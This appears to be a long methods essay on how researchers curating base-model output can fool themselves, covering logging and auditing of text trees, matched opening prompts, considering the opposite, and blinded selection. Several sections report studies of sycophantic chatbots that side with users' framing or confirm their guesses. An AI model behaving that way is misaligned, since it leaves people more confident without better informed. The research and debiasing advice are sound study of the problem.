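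Runs that go off topic complicate this. If 120 of the 200 do so, 12 of the remaining 80 reach the claim, which is 15%. Both figures are worth reporting, since 6% is how often the opening leads to the claim and 15% is how often on-topic runs reach it. Neither figure corrects for a slanted opening, which affects every run equally. Correcting for that requires a control prompt, as in the registered test.

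The researcher can also start runs partway down the tree to find out which choices mattered. Suppose the claim appears in 6% of runs started from the opening, 9% of those started after the fourth kept passage, and 50% of those started after the sixth. The fifth and sixth choices then account for most of the increase, and an auditor can check the log for what the researcher rejected at those two points. This is more useful than a total for the whole essay, because a reader can examine two choices properly in a few minutes.

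The runs are easy to generate but tedious to score. Two hundred runs of 30 passages total 6,000 passages, over 33 times as much text as the original tree. Checking only whether each run reaches the claim keeps the job manageable. Counting the supporting passages in every run would give a finer comparison, but few people will want to do it.

### Auditing a tree that is too large to read

One person can rate 180 continuations in an afternoon. Janus's largest tree is about 10,000 pages long, so an auditor has to sample passages from a tree that size.

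It is better to sample random branch points than random pages. The longest branch of that tree makes up about 3% of it, so 200 random pages would include only about six from the text that a reader would see. At each branch point, the auditor should read every sibling in shuffled order, with no sign of which one the curator kept. Half of the branch points should come from the branch that the write-up relies on and half from the rest of the tree. Recording the seed of the random number generator lets others confirm that the auditor didn't pick the branch points by hand.

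With 100 branch points and five siblings at each, the auditor reads 500 continuations. If 80 of the 100 kept passages support the claim, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points. If 30% of the 400 rejected passages support it, the margin is about ±5 points, or somewhat more because siblings resemble each other. These margins are nearly the same for a tree of 1,000 pages as for one of 10,000.

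Sampling often misses rare continuations. If one continuation in a thousand contains a decisive objection to the claim, a sample of 500 will miss it about 61% of the time. The auditor should also search the whole tree for phrases likely to appear in such an objection, such as "no difference" or "just as many errors".

In the studies by Reif and colleagues, merging outputs into a graph improved judgements of variety by 12 percentage points, while a plain list was 6 to 10 points better for detail. An auditor should therefore probably rate passages from plain text and use a merged view only to see where siblings diverge. Those outputs were short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game, and a graph of long argumentative passages would be much messier.

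### Whether seeing the alternatives changes anyone's mind

A log is useful for detecting bias afterwards, but keeping the curator from becoming convinced would be better. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people saw several outputs instead of one.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages written with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others argued for Germany. Readers who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. They also understood the passages better, after controlling for how many were correct and which came first. The benefit to comprehension was clear with two passages but not with three.

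Disagreement among the passages also made readers less willing to follow the model. Among readers who started with a different answer, 54 of 57 switched to the model's answer when they saw one passage or several that agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

How readers chose between conflicting passages matters more for a curator. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and others chose the one that matched what they already believed. One reader thought that one of two conflicting answers could be correct because it agreed with their own. Seeing varied passages made these readers think harder, but it also helped them find one that agreed with them.

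Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, found the same thing in a much smaller study. They showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer to a question in one condition and ten answers in two others. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could only have detected a large effect. In interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from variety. One felt that differing answers to a logic puzzle meant the model had no idea what it was talking about, while another thought that differing answers about the lightbulb showed how much it knew. A participant with a question about work-life balance trusted the model more with ten answers because "I can always find some information that I really approve of." Curation has more or less the same problem, since a researcher who chooses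 among many outputs can find one that they already agree with.

The most encouraging result comes from people who had a strong reason to look for errors. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of images. Participants reported an average of 0.53 claims per image when given one description and 2.24 when given a list of nine from three models. With the list, their rating of the descriptions' reliability also fell, from 5.78 to 4.76 out of 7. Across the study, correct reports of false or speculative claims rose from 18 to 69 and false alarms from 5 to 17, so about the same share of reports were correct. A summary of where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed did better still, with 91 correct reports and 13 false alarms.

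That last result suggests that a running count beside each branch point, such as "you have kept a supporting passage at 14 of the last 14 chances", could improve a log. Loom users already see the siblings side by side when they choose, so saving them adds nothing to what they saw at the time. A count would add information that they can't easily keep in their heads. Nobody appears to have tested this on curators. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, so a count might fail too, although those warnings were general statements about a slanted tool and a count would describe the curator's own choices.

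*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants agreed with a model's answer 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was not. An interviewee told Swoopes and colleagues that they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer were always the same. Consistency builds trust, but in a curated tree it may come from the curator's choices. By the last third of the invented essay, about three siblings in six support the claim, and a researcher who sees the same point three times in one batch could easily take it for the model's considered view.

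janus's experience is mixed as well. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, janus writes that seeing many completions at once "breaks a certain layer of the immersion", because each one is obviously just one possibility among many. It has made janus less emotionally affected by what GPT writes, though things that feel true still have an effect. Passages that feel true are the ones most likely to reinforce a belief. And janus was already viewing up to a dozen continuations at a time during the period of near-conviction that AI Dungeon had a new model, so the display didn't prevent that mistake.

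Logging probably does little to change what curators believe while they are working. Its main value is that someone can discover self-confirmation later.

### Whether an audience helps

Preregistration gives some reason to doubt that curators would choose more carefully if they knew someone else would read the log. Most of the psychologists whose preregistered plans Claesen and colleagues checked had not fully disclosed their changes, even though others could compare the plans with the papers.

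Those psychologists may never have expected anyone to check. A curator who knows that a named colleague will read 100 random branch points next Friday has more reason to select carefully, especially if the colleague has no stake in the claim. A supervisor who already likes the idea is a much weaker deterrent, since the curator can guess which choices will please them. Naming the auditor and the date before the project begins takes little effort and at least makes the audit more likely to happen.

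The write-up should also give the main counts, because few readers will open the tree. For the invented project, one sentence would be enough: "We generated 180 continuations, of which 54 supported the claim, and kept 30, of which 24 supported it; 12 of 200 uncurated runs also reached the claim." Readers who see these counts will judge the essay very differently from readers told only that the researcher "explored the idea with a base model".

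### How a log can fail

The most likely problem with a full log is that nobody will read it. The researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, and found even that much text overwhelming as a list. In one of the user studies, participants answered questions about 20 short outputs in each of two displays, and 18 of the 44 did not complete both, some because they ran out of time. Reviewing the whole tree at the end of a project is therefore unrealistic, and a short audit every week or so is more likely to get done.

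A curator's reasons for keeping passages are worth little if written afterwards, because someone who has finished an essay knows where each passage led and will naturally describe an early choice as the start of a promising argument. Time stamps let an auditor discard any reason entered after the next batch appeared. Reasons recorded on time can still be wrong. People who knowingly use a one-sided method still call themselves objective, so a curator may sincerely write "better prose" repeatedly while choosing passages they agree with. If the second rater finds that the kept passages were no better written than the rejected ones from the same batch, the auditor should disregard those reasons.

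Writing reasons also interrupts the work. At ten seconds each, 30 reasons take only five minutes. In a project with thousands of branch points they would take many hours, and most people would soon stop giving reasons or type the same word every time. A reasonable compromise is for the software to ask for a reason at one in ten branch points, chosen at random.

Privacy is an obstacle to publishing a tree, which may contain colleagues' unpublished ideas or personal material that the researcher never meant anyone to see. janus develops ideas in dialogue with simulations of alignment researchers, and publishing a tree of those dialogues could attribute thousands of words to real people who never wrote them. Researchers who expect to publish everything may also explore less freely, or delete branches beforehand without saying so.

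Researchers can instead keep the tree private, publish a hash of the file and the counts, and let one trusted auditor read the sample. If the auditor must not see a passage, the researcher should replace it with a marker and still include it in the totals. If a third of the rejected branches are hidden, the auditor will then know that the rest can establish little.

Finally, a log contains only what the model generated. All 180 continuations in the invented project start from one opening that presents the idea as true. The researcher could save all of them, give honest reasons, and pass a careful audit, and the tree would still contain nothing that started from the idea being false. The auditor can note which framings are missing, but adding them requires generating more text.

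## Generating text that argues against the idea

A base model doesn't follow requests, so a researcher can't ask it for counterarguments as they could with an assistant model. To get the arguments missing from the log, the researcher has to write the beginning of a document in which the claim is false and have the model continue it.

### Three matched openings

One opposing document is better than none, but it is hard to interpret if it differs from the original in length, tone and detail as well as in its conclusion. It is better to write several openings that differ only in their framing.

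| Framing | Opening |
|---|---|
| Established | "Several teams have now measured whether training a language model to agree with its users makes it worse at finding errors in proofs. It does. The clearest reason is that" |
| Refuted | "Several teams have now measured whether training a language model to agree with its users makes it worse at finding errors in proofs. It does not. The clearest reason is that" |
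| Open | "Several teams have now measured whether training a language model to agree with its users makes it worse at finding errors in proofs. They disagree. The clearest reason is that" |

Only one short sentence changes between the openings, because if the first cited a famous laboratory and the second cited a blog, the model might write better arguments after the first just because of the source. The open version should produce reasons why results could conflict, for instance that one team used much harder proofs, and these reasons may help most in designing a real experiment.

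The researcher then grows a separate tree from each opening. With six siblings at each of ten branch points, the three trees contain 180 continuations, as many as the original essay. At every branch point, the researcher keeps the sibling that gives the most specific reason for what its opening asserts. It also helps to switch trees after every branch point, so that the researcher doesn't leave the refuted tree until the end of the day, when they are tired. The researcher should never move passages between trees, because a paragraph from the established tree changes the framing of everything after it.

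### Why counting the arguments doesn't help

Suppose 52 of the 60 continuations in the established tree support the claim, and 49 of the 60 in the refuted tree oppose it. Each opening largely determines which side its tree takes, so both counts would probably be much the same if the claim were false. The small difference between them is therefore little reason to favor the claim. Uncurated runs would have the same problem because they would start from the same openings.

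Framing has a measurable effect even on chat models. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave six of them 500 questions from each of three collections: disputes from Reddit about who had behaved badly, pairs of answers to compare, and yes-or-no debate topics. To each question they added a remark that leaned towards one answer or away from it, such as "I'm certain" that the person was, or was not, in the wrong. The remarks contained no facts. The score for each model is

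S = log10 [(P(answer, when nudged towards it) + τ) / (P(answer, when nudged away from it) + τ)]

where τ is one millionth, to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. On the Reddit disputes, the averages ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often. For a base model the framing is part of the document and not just a user's opinion, so the effect is probably larger.

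Bhalla and Gligorić also tried two ways of reducing the effect on the debate questions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic (not to side with the user regardless of the facts) reduced the effect in some models but made it worse in Llama 4 Scout. Counterfactual prompting, in which the model first read ten worked examples, was much more effective. Each example explained what the user's remark implied, what the answer would be if the remark had implied the opposite, and what general knowledge suggested, before giving an answer. For remarks expressing certainty, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, ended at −0.37.

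These results favour writing out the opposite assumption over asking for fairness. However, Bhalla and Gligorić chose questions with no agreed right answer, so their score measures only consistency. A model that scores zero gives the same answer whichever way the user leans, but a curator can still get a wrong answer from it.

### An objection that somebody can check

The opposing tree is useful when it contains a specific objection that the researcher hadn't thought of. Suppose that, after "It does not", the model writes that agreeable models still notice the errors but don't mention them when the user seems proud of the proof. Agreeable models would then report fewer errors without being any worse at finding them.

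To check the objection, the researcher can give the agreeable model proofs with no named author and ask only for the numbers of the faulty lines. If the gap with the original model disappears, the training changed which errors the model reported but not which ones it found, so the claim was wrong as worded. The result doesn't depend on how many outputs the researcher went through to find the objection.

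Many generated objections can't be used to test a claim. "Critics consider the effect overstated", for example, predicts nothing that the claim doesn't also predict. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe strong inference, a scientific method that starts with plausible alternatives and then collects data that can distinguish between them. A curator can apply the same standard by writing down, for each objection, a result that it predicts and the original claim does not, and dropping the objection if no such result comes to mind. Ten branch points might leave two or three objections to test, which is worth an afternoon's work.

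### How agreeable examples mislead a fair-minded person

A curator who reads the supporting text critically may still need text that argues against the idea. Batista and Griffiths give a mathematical explanation in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a person with no confirmation bias, who updates beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires but mistakenly assumes that a chatbot's examples come from the real world.

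The person has seen some initial data, d0, and believes each possible hypothesis h with probability p(h | d0). They pick a guess g, choosing each hypothesis as often as they believe it, and tell the chatbot. An unbiased source ignores the guess and draws its next example from the true process. After n such examples, the logarithm of the person's belief in h is, apart from a constant,

log p(h | d0) + Σ log p(di | h)

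As n grows, the sum increasingly favours whichever hypothesis best predicts the real data, so the person approaches the truth.

A sycophantic source draws its example d from p(d | g), as if the guess were true. The person updates in the usual way. Averaged over the guesses people might make and the examples they might receive, the new belief in h is

Σd { p(d | h) p(h | d0) / [Σk p(d | k) p(k | d0)] } × [Σg p(d | g) p(g | d0)]

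The two sums in square brackets are equal, because k and g both run over every hypothesis the person might hold. They cancel, leaving Σd p(d | h) p(h | d0). This equals p(h | d0), the belief the person started with, so on average people learn nothing.

Each person still becomes more certain. Suppose 100 people think a claim is 60% likely, and that a certain kind of passage makes up 80% of the text if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. About 60 of them tell the chatbot that the claim is true. Each will typically see eight such passages out of ten, which raises their belief from 60% to 99.98%. The other 40 say it is false and become nearly certain of that. The average belief in the claim is still about 60%, and this happens whether or not the claim is true.

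A curator's opening has the same effect as the guess. The base model continues it as though it were true, and the curator gains confidence from text that contains no new information about the world. Unlike the imaginary person, curators know where their text comes from and could in principle discount it, although the warnings in the autocomplete experiments didn't help.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, one of five chatbots running GPT-5.1 showed them another triple that fitted the rule. Most people start with a guess that is too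 narrow, such as "increases by 2", and a triple like 8-10-12 seems to confirm it.

| Chatbot | How it chose the triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about triples, only to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
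| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instructions beyond running the task | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Even among people who never found the rule, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points while the disconfirming one lowered it by 15.8. The default chatbot was not instructed to flatter anyone, yet its results on both measures were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming chatbot.

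Disconfirming examples clearly made people less sure of wrong answers, but the evidence that they helped people find the right one is weaker. The 5.7-point gap between the disconfirming and confirming groups could easily be chance (p = .143). The 8.2-point gap between the disconfirming and default groups passed a one-sided test that Batista and Griffiths had registered in advance (p = .043), but its two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

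### Why random examples did better

The random chatbot's success raises doubts about arguing against the idea as a safeguard. Batista and Griffiths found a difference of 23.6 points between the random and default chatbots, which is far too large to be chance, but they report no test of random against disconfirming examples. The gap between those two was 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 27, given roughly 100 people in each group. It is probably real, although it was not one of their registered predictions.

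Dropout might account for some of the difference between the groups. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and those who left may well have been the most confused. If just as many had left before stating a final rule, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still well above 14.1%. The effect on the confidence figures is harder to judge because nobody knows how sure the missing people were.

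A likely explanation is that a disconfirming example still depends on the guess. If someone proposes "increases by 2" and sees 2-8-14, they can switch to "increases by the same amount each time". A random triple such as 40-6-18 breaks that rule too, along with any rule about ascending order. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.1 sometimes invented poor disconfirming triples, since it had to produce each one during the conversation, whereas the random triples came from a prepared list.

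In the invented project, all three matched openings are about whether agreeable models find fewer errors. It would be sensible to add a fourth that leaves this question out, such as "Several teams have now measured how training a language model to agree with its users changes its work on proofs. The most surprising change was". This might produce an idea beyond a yes or no to that question, for example that a model trained to agree becomes better at explaining errors once somebody else has found them.

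The comparison is limited because every random triple obeyed the true rule and was therefore a small piece of real evidence, while a base model's text is not evidence even when the opening is neutral. The task was also short and abstract, and participants had no reason to care about their guesses. A researcher who has spent a month on an idea might be much more reluctant to give it up.

### Prompting models to look for counterexamples

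Language models also tend to test their guesses on examples that fit them. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which analyses 1,200 rule-discovery games, models that used more of their tests this way were much less likely to find the rule. Such a test can prove a guess wrong if the true rule is narrower than the guess, but not if it is broader, as in Wason's task.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods developed to help people with this task also help models. A model saw a triple, guessed the hidden rule, proposed a triple of its own, learned whether it fitted, and repeated this for up to 45 turns. One method, Think-in-Opposites, told the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. The other, Dual-Goal, gave the model two rules to find, "DAX" for triples that fit and "MED" for all the rest, so a triple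 that didn't fit the first rule counted as an example of the second instead of a failure.

According to the paper's abstract, these prompts raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven set-ups, but these figures match the average for the six in which the model reasoned at length before answering. In those six, the rate rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and to 57% with Dual-Goal. In the five where the model answered directly, the rate rose from about 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

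A base model doesn't reason before it writes, so a curator should expect results closer to the second group. This is another reason to put the opposition into the opening rather than rely on the model to apply a method. Researchers who also use an assistant with a reasoning mode could ask it for the opposites, for example by having it list the planned experiment's features and reverse them one at a time. If the plan uses short proofs by students, reversing both features gives long proofs by professionals, and the claim may hold for only one of the two kinds.

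The models in these games learned after every test whether their triple fitted the rule, but a tree of generated text provides no such feedback. The prompts helped models choose better tests, so a curator who never runs the tests won't get the benefit.

### What considering the opposite does for people

Psychologists have tried similar methods on people for over forty years. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than asking them to be fair.

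Stafford (2017) describes the first experiment in detail in *How to overcome bias*. People with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They still rated the studies that agreed with them as better, and their views still became more extreme. The bias disappeared in another group, who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

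That question can be used at a branch point with very little change. Before keeping a supporting passage, the curator asks whether they would have kept an equally well-written passage that reached the opposite conclusion. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require generating any extra text. It may give the most benefit for the effort of any method in this section, although nobody seems to have tried it on curators.

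Later experiments have been less encouraging. *What happened and what proves you wrong*, a study of police investigations with 293 participants, tested instructions to concentrate on the evidence instead of a suspect, to try to disprove one's own beliefs, or to do both. None made people's ratings of an innocent suspect's guilt more accurate. Nearly everyone passed the attention checks, so inattention doesn't explain the result. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a high starting figure inflated people's ratings. Considering the opposite lowered some of these ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and had no clear effect on others. A general instruction to prove oneself wrong may be too vague to follow, whereas Lord and colleagues gave people one precise question and told them when to ask it.

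### Any plausible alternative

The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the idea. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked 115 baseball fans to estimate the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division that season. The average estimate was 46% among fans who had only read about the teams, and 69% among those who had also written an explanation of how the Expos might have won, knowing that this was hypothetical.

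This explanation effect could also bias curators. One short writing exercise about an imaginary result raised people's estimates by 23 percentage points, and a curator may spend days assembling an explanation of why a claim is true.

Some fans then explained how another team might have won. This removed most or all of the effect when the other team was a reasonable contender. The average fell to 45% after fans explained a win by the St. Louis Cardinals, 51% for the Chicago Cubs, and 45% for a team the fans chose. After fans explained a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that everyone expected to finish last, the average was 64%, which was not statistically different from the average among fans who never considered an alternative.

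One plausible alternative for the invented project is that agreeable models find errors but don't mention them. Another is that any training to please users makes answers shorter and therefore less thorough. Each should have its own opening. An essay arguing that agreeable models are brilliant at finding errors would be closer to the Marlins example.

### Weak opposing text

The results for the Marlins suggest that this safeguard is most likely to fail when the refuted tree contains only weak arguments. Reading them will barely change the researcher's belief, and may even strengthen it, because the researcher can now say that they looked for objections and found no good ones.

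Base models can produce weak objections to a claim for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Few people may have written against the claim, or the opening may read like the start of a bad student essay. Before drawing any conclusion, the researcher should ask someone who knows the subject to rate how plausible the best objection is. If the rating is low, the researcher should try another alternative or a better opening, and record that the first attempt failed.

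Demanding a long list of objections might make self-confirmation worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and learn who had won. Some then listed ways the war could have gone differently. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who listed nothing gave the actual result a 58% chance when asked to ignore their knowledge of the outcome. Those asked to list two alternatives said 54%, and those asked for ten said 68%. Sanna and colleagues think the students found it so hard to list ten that they concluded there couldn't be many.

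It would be unwise to rely on the war study's figures. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* records that journals have retracted eight of Sanna's papers, and that he resigned from the University of Michigan after another researcher questioned the data. The war study is not among the eight. However, Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine effects from Sanna's studies in this area, including the war study, and found that all were larger than a standard deviation, far above what other researchers usually get. Schwarz replied there that the pattern fits many other studies and that there is no reason to expect a replication to fail.

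The mechanism might not apply to curators, since a base model can write ten objections in seconds. But curators could still have difficulty finding good ones. Someone who reads 60 continuations looking for ten good objections, and finds three, may decide that the claim is almost impossible to refute. Asking for the best two or three avoids this problem and has no drawback.

A refuted opening makes the base model something like a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whatever they personally think. A colleague's sincere doubt is some evidence against a claim, because people often doubt things for a reason, such as having tried the experiment. The opposing tree doesn't provide this evidence, even with better prompts, because it would exist whether or not there was any reason for doubt. It can suggest things to check, but it doesn't replace criticism from real colleagues.

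### False balance

Three trees of equal size can make a well-supported claim look more doubtful than it is. A base model will write a fluent refutation of almost anything, including the link between smoking and lung cancer. A reader who sees ten polished pages on each side may reasonably assume that experts disagree.

How likely this is depends partly on how considering the opposite works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, discusses the possibility that people just average the two sides, or choose the middle of the scale because they feel uncertain. Either habit would be harmful when one side is right. Hirt and Markman found evidence against averaging. In their second experiment, some people explained two versions of the same outcome, one more extreme than the other. Averaging the two should have left their judgements biased towards that outcome,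 but the bias disappeared. They conclude that a second explanation makes people think of further possibilities. Still, people can lose confidence very quickly, as they did when the random chatbot lowered it by 57 points in a few minutes.

The researcher can avoid false balance by letting only the results of checks change the odds on the claim. If earlier experiments put those odds at 20 to 1, a generated objection that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true leaves them unchanged, however well the model wrote it. The researcher then runs the check with the faulty line numbers. If the claim would pass this check 90% of the time when true and 10% of the time when false, passing raises the odds to 180 to 1, and failing lowers them to about 2 to 1. The write-up should therefore describe the objections checked and the results, and leave out how many pages each tree produced.

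### Unequal effort

Equal treatment of the three trees depends on a curator who wants one of them to win. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. A curator who reads the refuted tree this way will spend plenty of time on it and still treat it unfairly, so recording the hours isn't enough to show equal treatment.

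Some of the unfairness is visible in the log. The researcher may have cut or retried passages in one tree and accepted first drafts in another, or may have given much more detailed reasons for rejecting opposing passages. Fixing the number of continuations in advance removes some opportunities for unfairness, and asking the question from the death penalty experiment at every branch point in all three trees might remove a few more.

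A researcher can follow the rule and still choose an objection that is easy to answer. Among six opposing siblings, two may be equally specific, and one of those may concern a flaw the researcher has already fixed. If the researcher chooses that one, the result is a respectable opposing essay and a satisfying reply, but the objection that could have refuted the claim stays in a rejected branch. The researcher may not notice, because the easier objection will probably also seem more sensible.

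## Having someone else select, or selecting blind

A researcher can unknowingly pick the easy objection only because they know which answer they want. Blinding removes that knowledge by withholding facts that could bias the judge. The researcher can also let a person or model with no stake in the claim choose. It makes sense to do both, because a colleague who knows what the researcher hopes to find may try to help them find it.

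Someone who chooses one of six siblings at each of 30 branch points adds at most 77.5 bits of selection, whether or not they know the claim. Blinding should reduce how many of those bits depend on whether a passage supports the claim.

### Four arrangements

| Who selects | What to hide | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| The curator, from shuffled text | Which opening the text came from, and which model in the text is the agreeable one | The curator's memory of the project; reasoning that gives the framing away |
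| A second person, using a written criterion | The claim, the prompt, and what the curator has kept or praised | Earlier passages that already lean towards the claim; the curator's known opinions |
| Two people, separately | The same, plus each other's choices | The same hints, which reach both people |
| A model | The same, in every message it receives | The text itself; the order of the siblings |

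Curators can blind themselves only if they have more than one tree. With the three matched openings, a program can pick a tree at random, hide its opening, shuffle the siblings and show them to the curator, who chooses one without knowing whether the choice will strengthen the case for or against the claim. The wording of a sibling can still give a strong hint, for example if it begins "The agreeable model missed".

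Physicists address a similar problem with blind analysis, in which a computer alters the data so that scientists don't know their results until they have nearly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). For example, the computer might add a secret number to every measurement. For the essay, a program could replace "the agreeable model" and "the original model" with "Model P" and "Model Q", swapping the letters at random from one branch point to the next. A curator who reads "Model P found fewer errors" then can't tell which model the passage favours. The program has to restore the real names before the base model continues, because otherwise the rest of the essay will be about P and Q.

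Swapping model names won't hide everything. Anyone who reads that Model P found fewer errors "because it didn't want to upset the author" can tell which model P is. Medical researchers face the same problem. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) excluded trials in which assessors had clearly worked out who received the treatment, for instance because an X-ray showed the ceramic material it used. For their own ratings, they blanked out the relevant results in the trial reports, and nobody saw those results by accident. Redacting text can therefore work, but somebody who already knows the claim has to do it.

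An easy way to check the blinding is to ask the selector, after each choice, to guess which of the three openings the text came from. The selector would get about 10 of 30 guesses right by chance, so 20 right guesses would mean that the blinding had failed.

When a second person selects, the researcher's view usually influences the choice most through the essay so far. After five pages arguing for the claim, a supporting passage will often be the most natural continuation, and a neutral colleague may choose it for that reason alone. Showing the colleague only the last sentence or two reduces this influence. The colleague could also choose from the siblings alone, record the choice, and then read the earlier text, giving a reason for any change. Forensic scientists call this order sequential unmasking. For example, an examiner might describe a crime-scene fingerprint before looking at the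 suspect's.

### One branch point, step by step

Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, agree to select for the invented project. They know that the essay compares two models' work on proofs, but not what the researcher expects. Their written criterion is to keep the passage that says most exactly what somebody checking for errors would see. At the sixth branch point, the text so far ends with "We then gave both models the same proofs with the author's name at the top." The siblings are:

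- A: "Model P missed the faulty lemma in 14 of the 20 proofs."
- B: "Both models marked the same lines, but Model P apologised first."
- C: "The results were striking and call for more research."
- D: "Model P did worse, as everyone had expected."
- E: "Model Q's reports were twice as long."
- F: "Opinions differed about what this meant."

The selection then goes as follows.

1. The program shuffles the siblings separately for Ana and Ben, and shows them only the sentence before.
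2. Working alone, each marks every sibling as passing or failing the criterion. Ana passes A, B and E. Ben passes A and B, because he thinks that the length of a report says nothing about errors.
3. Each picks a favourite. Ana picks A and Ben picks B.
4. Because they disagree, the program chooses between A and B at random, and B wins.
5. The program restores the real names, logs both sets of marks, and generates the next six siblings from B.

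Model P is the agreeable model here, so the researcher would probably have kept A. The essay now continues from a passage in which agreeable training made no difference to the errors found. The random draw matters because a researcher who settles every disagreement regains much of the control over which passages are kept.

### Measuring agreement

Two people who both pass about half of all passages will agree half the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

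κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

At this branch point, Ana and Ben agree on five of the six siblings, so p_o is 0.83. Ana passes three and Ben passes two, so by chance they would both pass a sibling with probability (3/6)(2/6) and both reject it with probability (3/6)(4/6). The probability of agreeing by chance is the sum of these, 0.5, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.67. If Ben had also passed F, kappa would have been 0.33. Six items are far too few for a stable figure, so Ana and Ben should calculate kappa over the whole project.

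| | Ben passes | Ben fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana passes | 48 | 18 |
| Ana fails | 12 | 102 |

They agree on 150 of the 180 siblings (83%). They would agree on 54% by chance, or (66/180)(60/180) + (114/180)(120/180), so kappa is 0.63, which is respectable for a judgement about prose. A kappa near zero would mean that the criterion was too vague to guide anyone and that each choice depended on who made it.

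Two selectors who often agree may still be biased, because both may have picked up the same hints. Even when only one of them knows the facts that could bias a judgment, a strong bias can produce very little disagreement. In the medical trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, yet the unblinded assessors made treatments look considerably better. Reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients would have removed the difference.

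Looking at which way people disagree is more useful. Suppose a colleague who doesn't know the claim goes back to the original essay and chooses again at all 30 branch points. The colleague and the researcher pick the same sibling at 18 of them. At the other 12, only the researcher picks a supporting passage in nine cases, and only the colleague does in one. If knowing the claim made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time.

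This also helps to explain the 24 supporting passages in the original essay. An indifferent curator would have kept about nine, and the colleague, choosing from the same siblings, keeps 16. The researcher kept eight more than the colleague, probably because of the researcher's own preference. The about seven additional passages that the colleague keeps, compared with an indifferent curator, may be better written or may just fit the slanted text around them.

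Independent selectors can disagree widely even when nobody has done anything wrong. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but estimates ranged from slightly less likely to several times as likely. The teams rated one another's methods before anyone saw the results, so they could not favor a method because of its answer. A project with two selectors could grow a separate tree for each instead of merging their choices, and report whether both trees lead to the claim.

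### Evidence from medicine and biology

Blinding has more evidence behind it than the other safeguards, but nearly all of it concerns measuring things, not choosing text. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a study of nerve connections in mice with a mutation that causes motor neurone disease, gives a small example. One experimenter measured a sample of cells without knowing which mice had the mutation, and found no significant difference. When the same person measured the same slices and some others, knowing which mice had the mutation, the connections looked about 20% smaller in the mutant mice. The experimenter didn't know that anyone was studying blinding, but this was only one person, so the result doesn't show how common such differences are.

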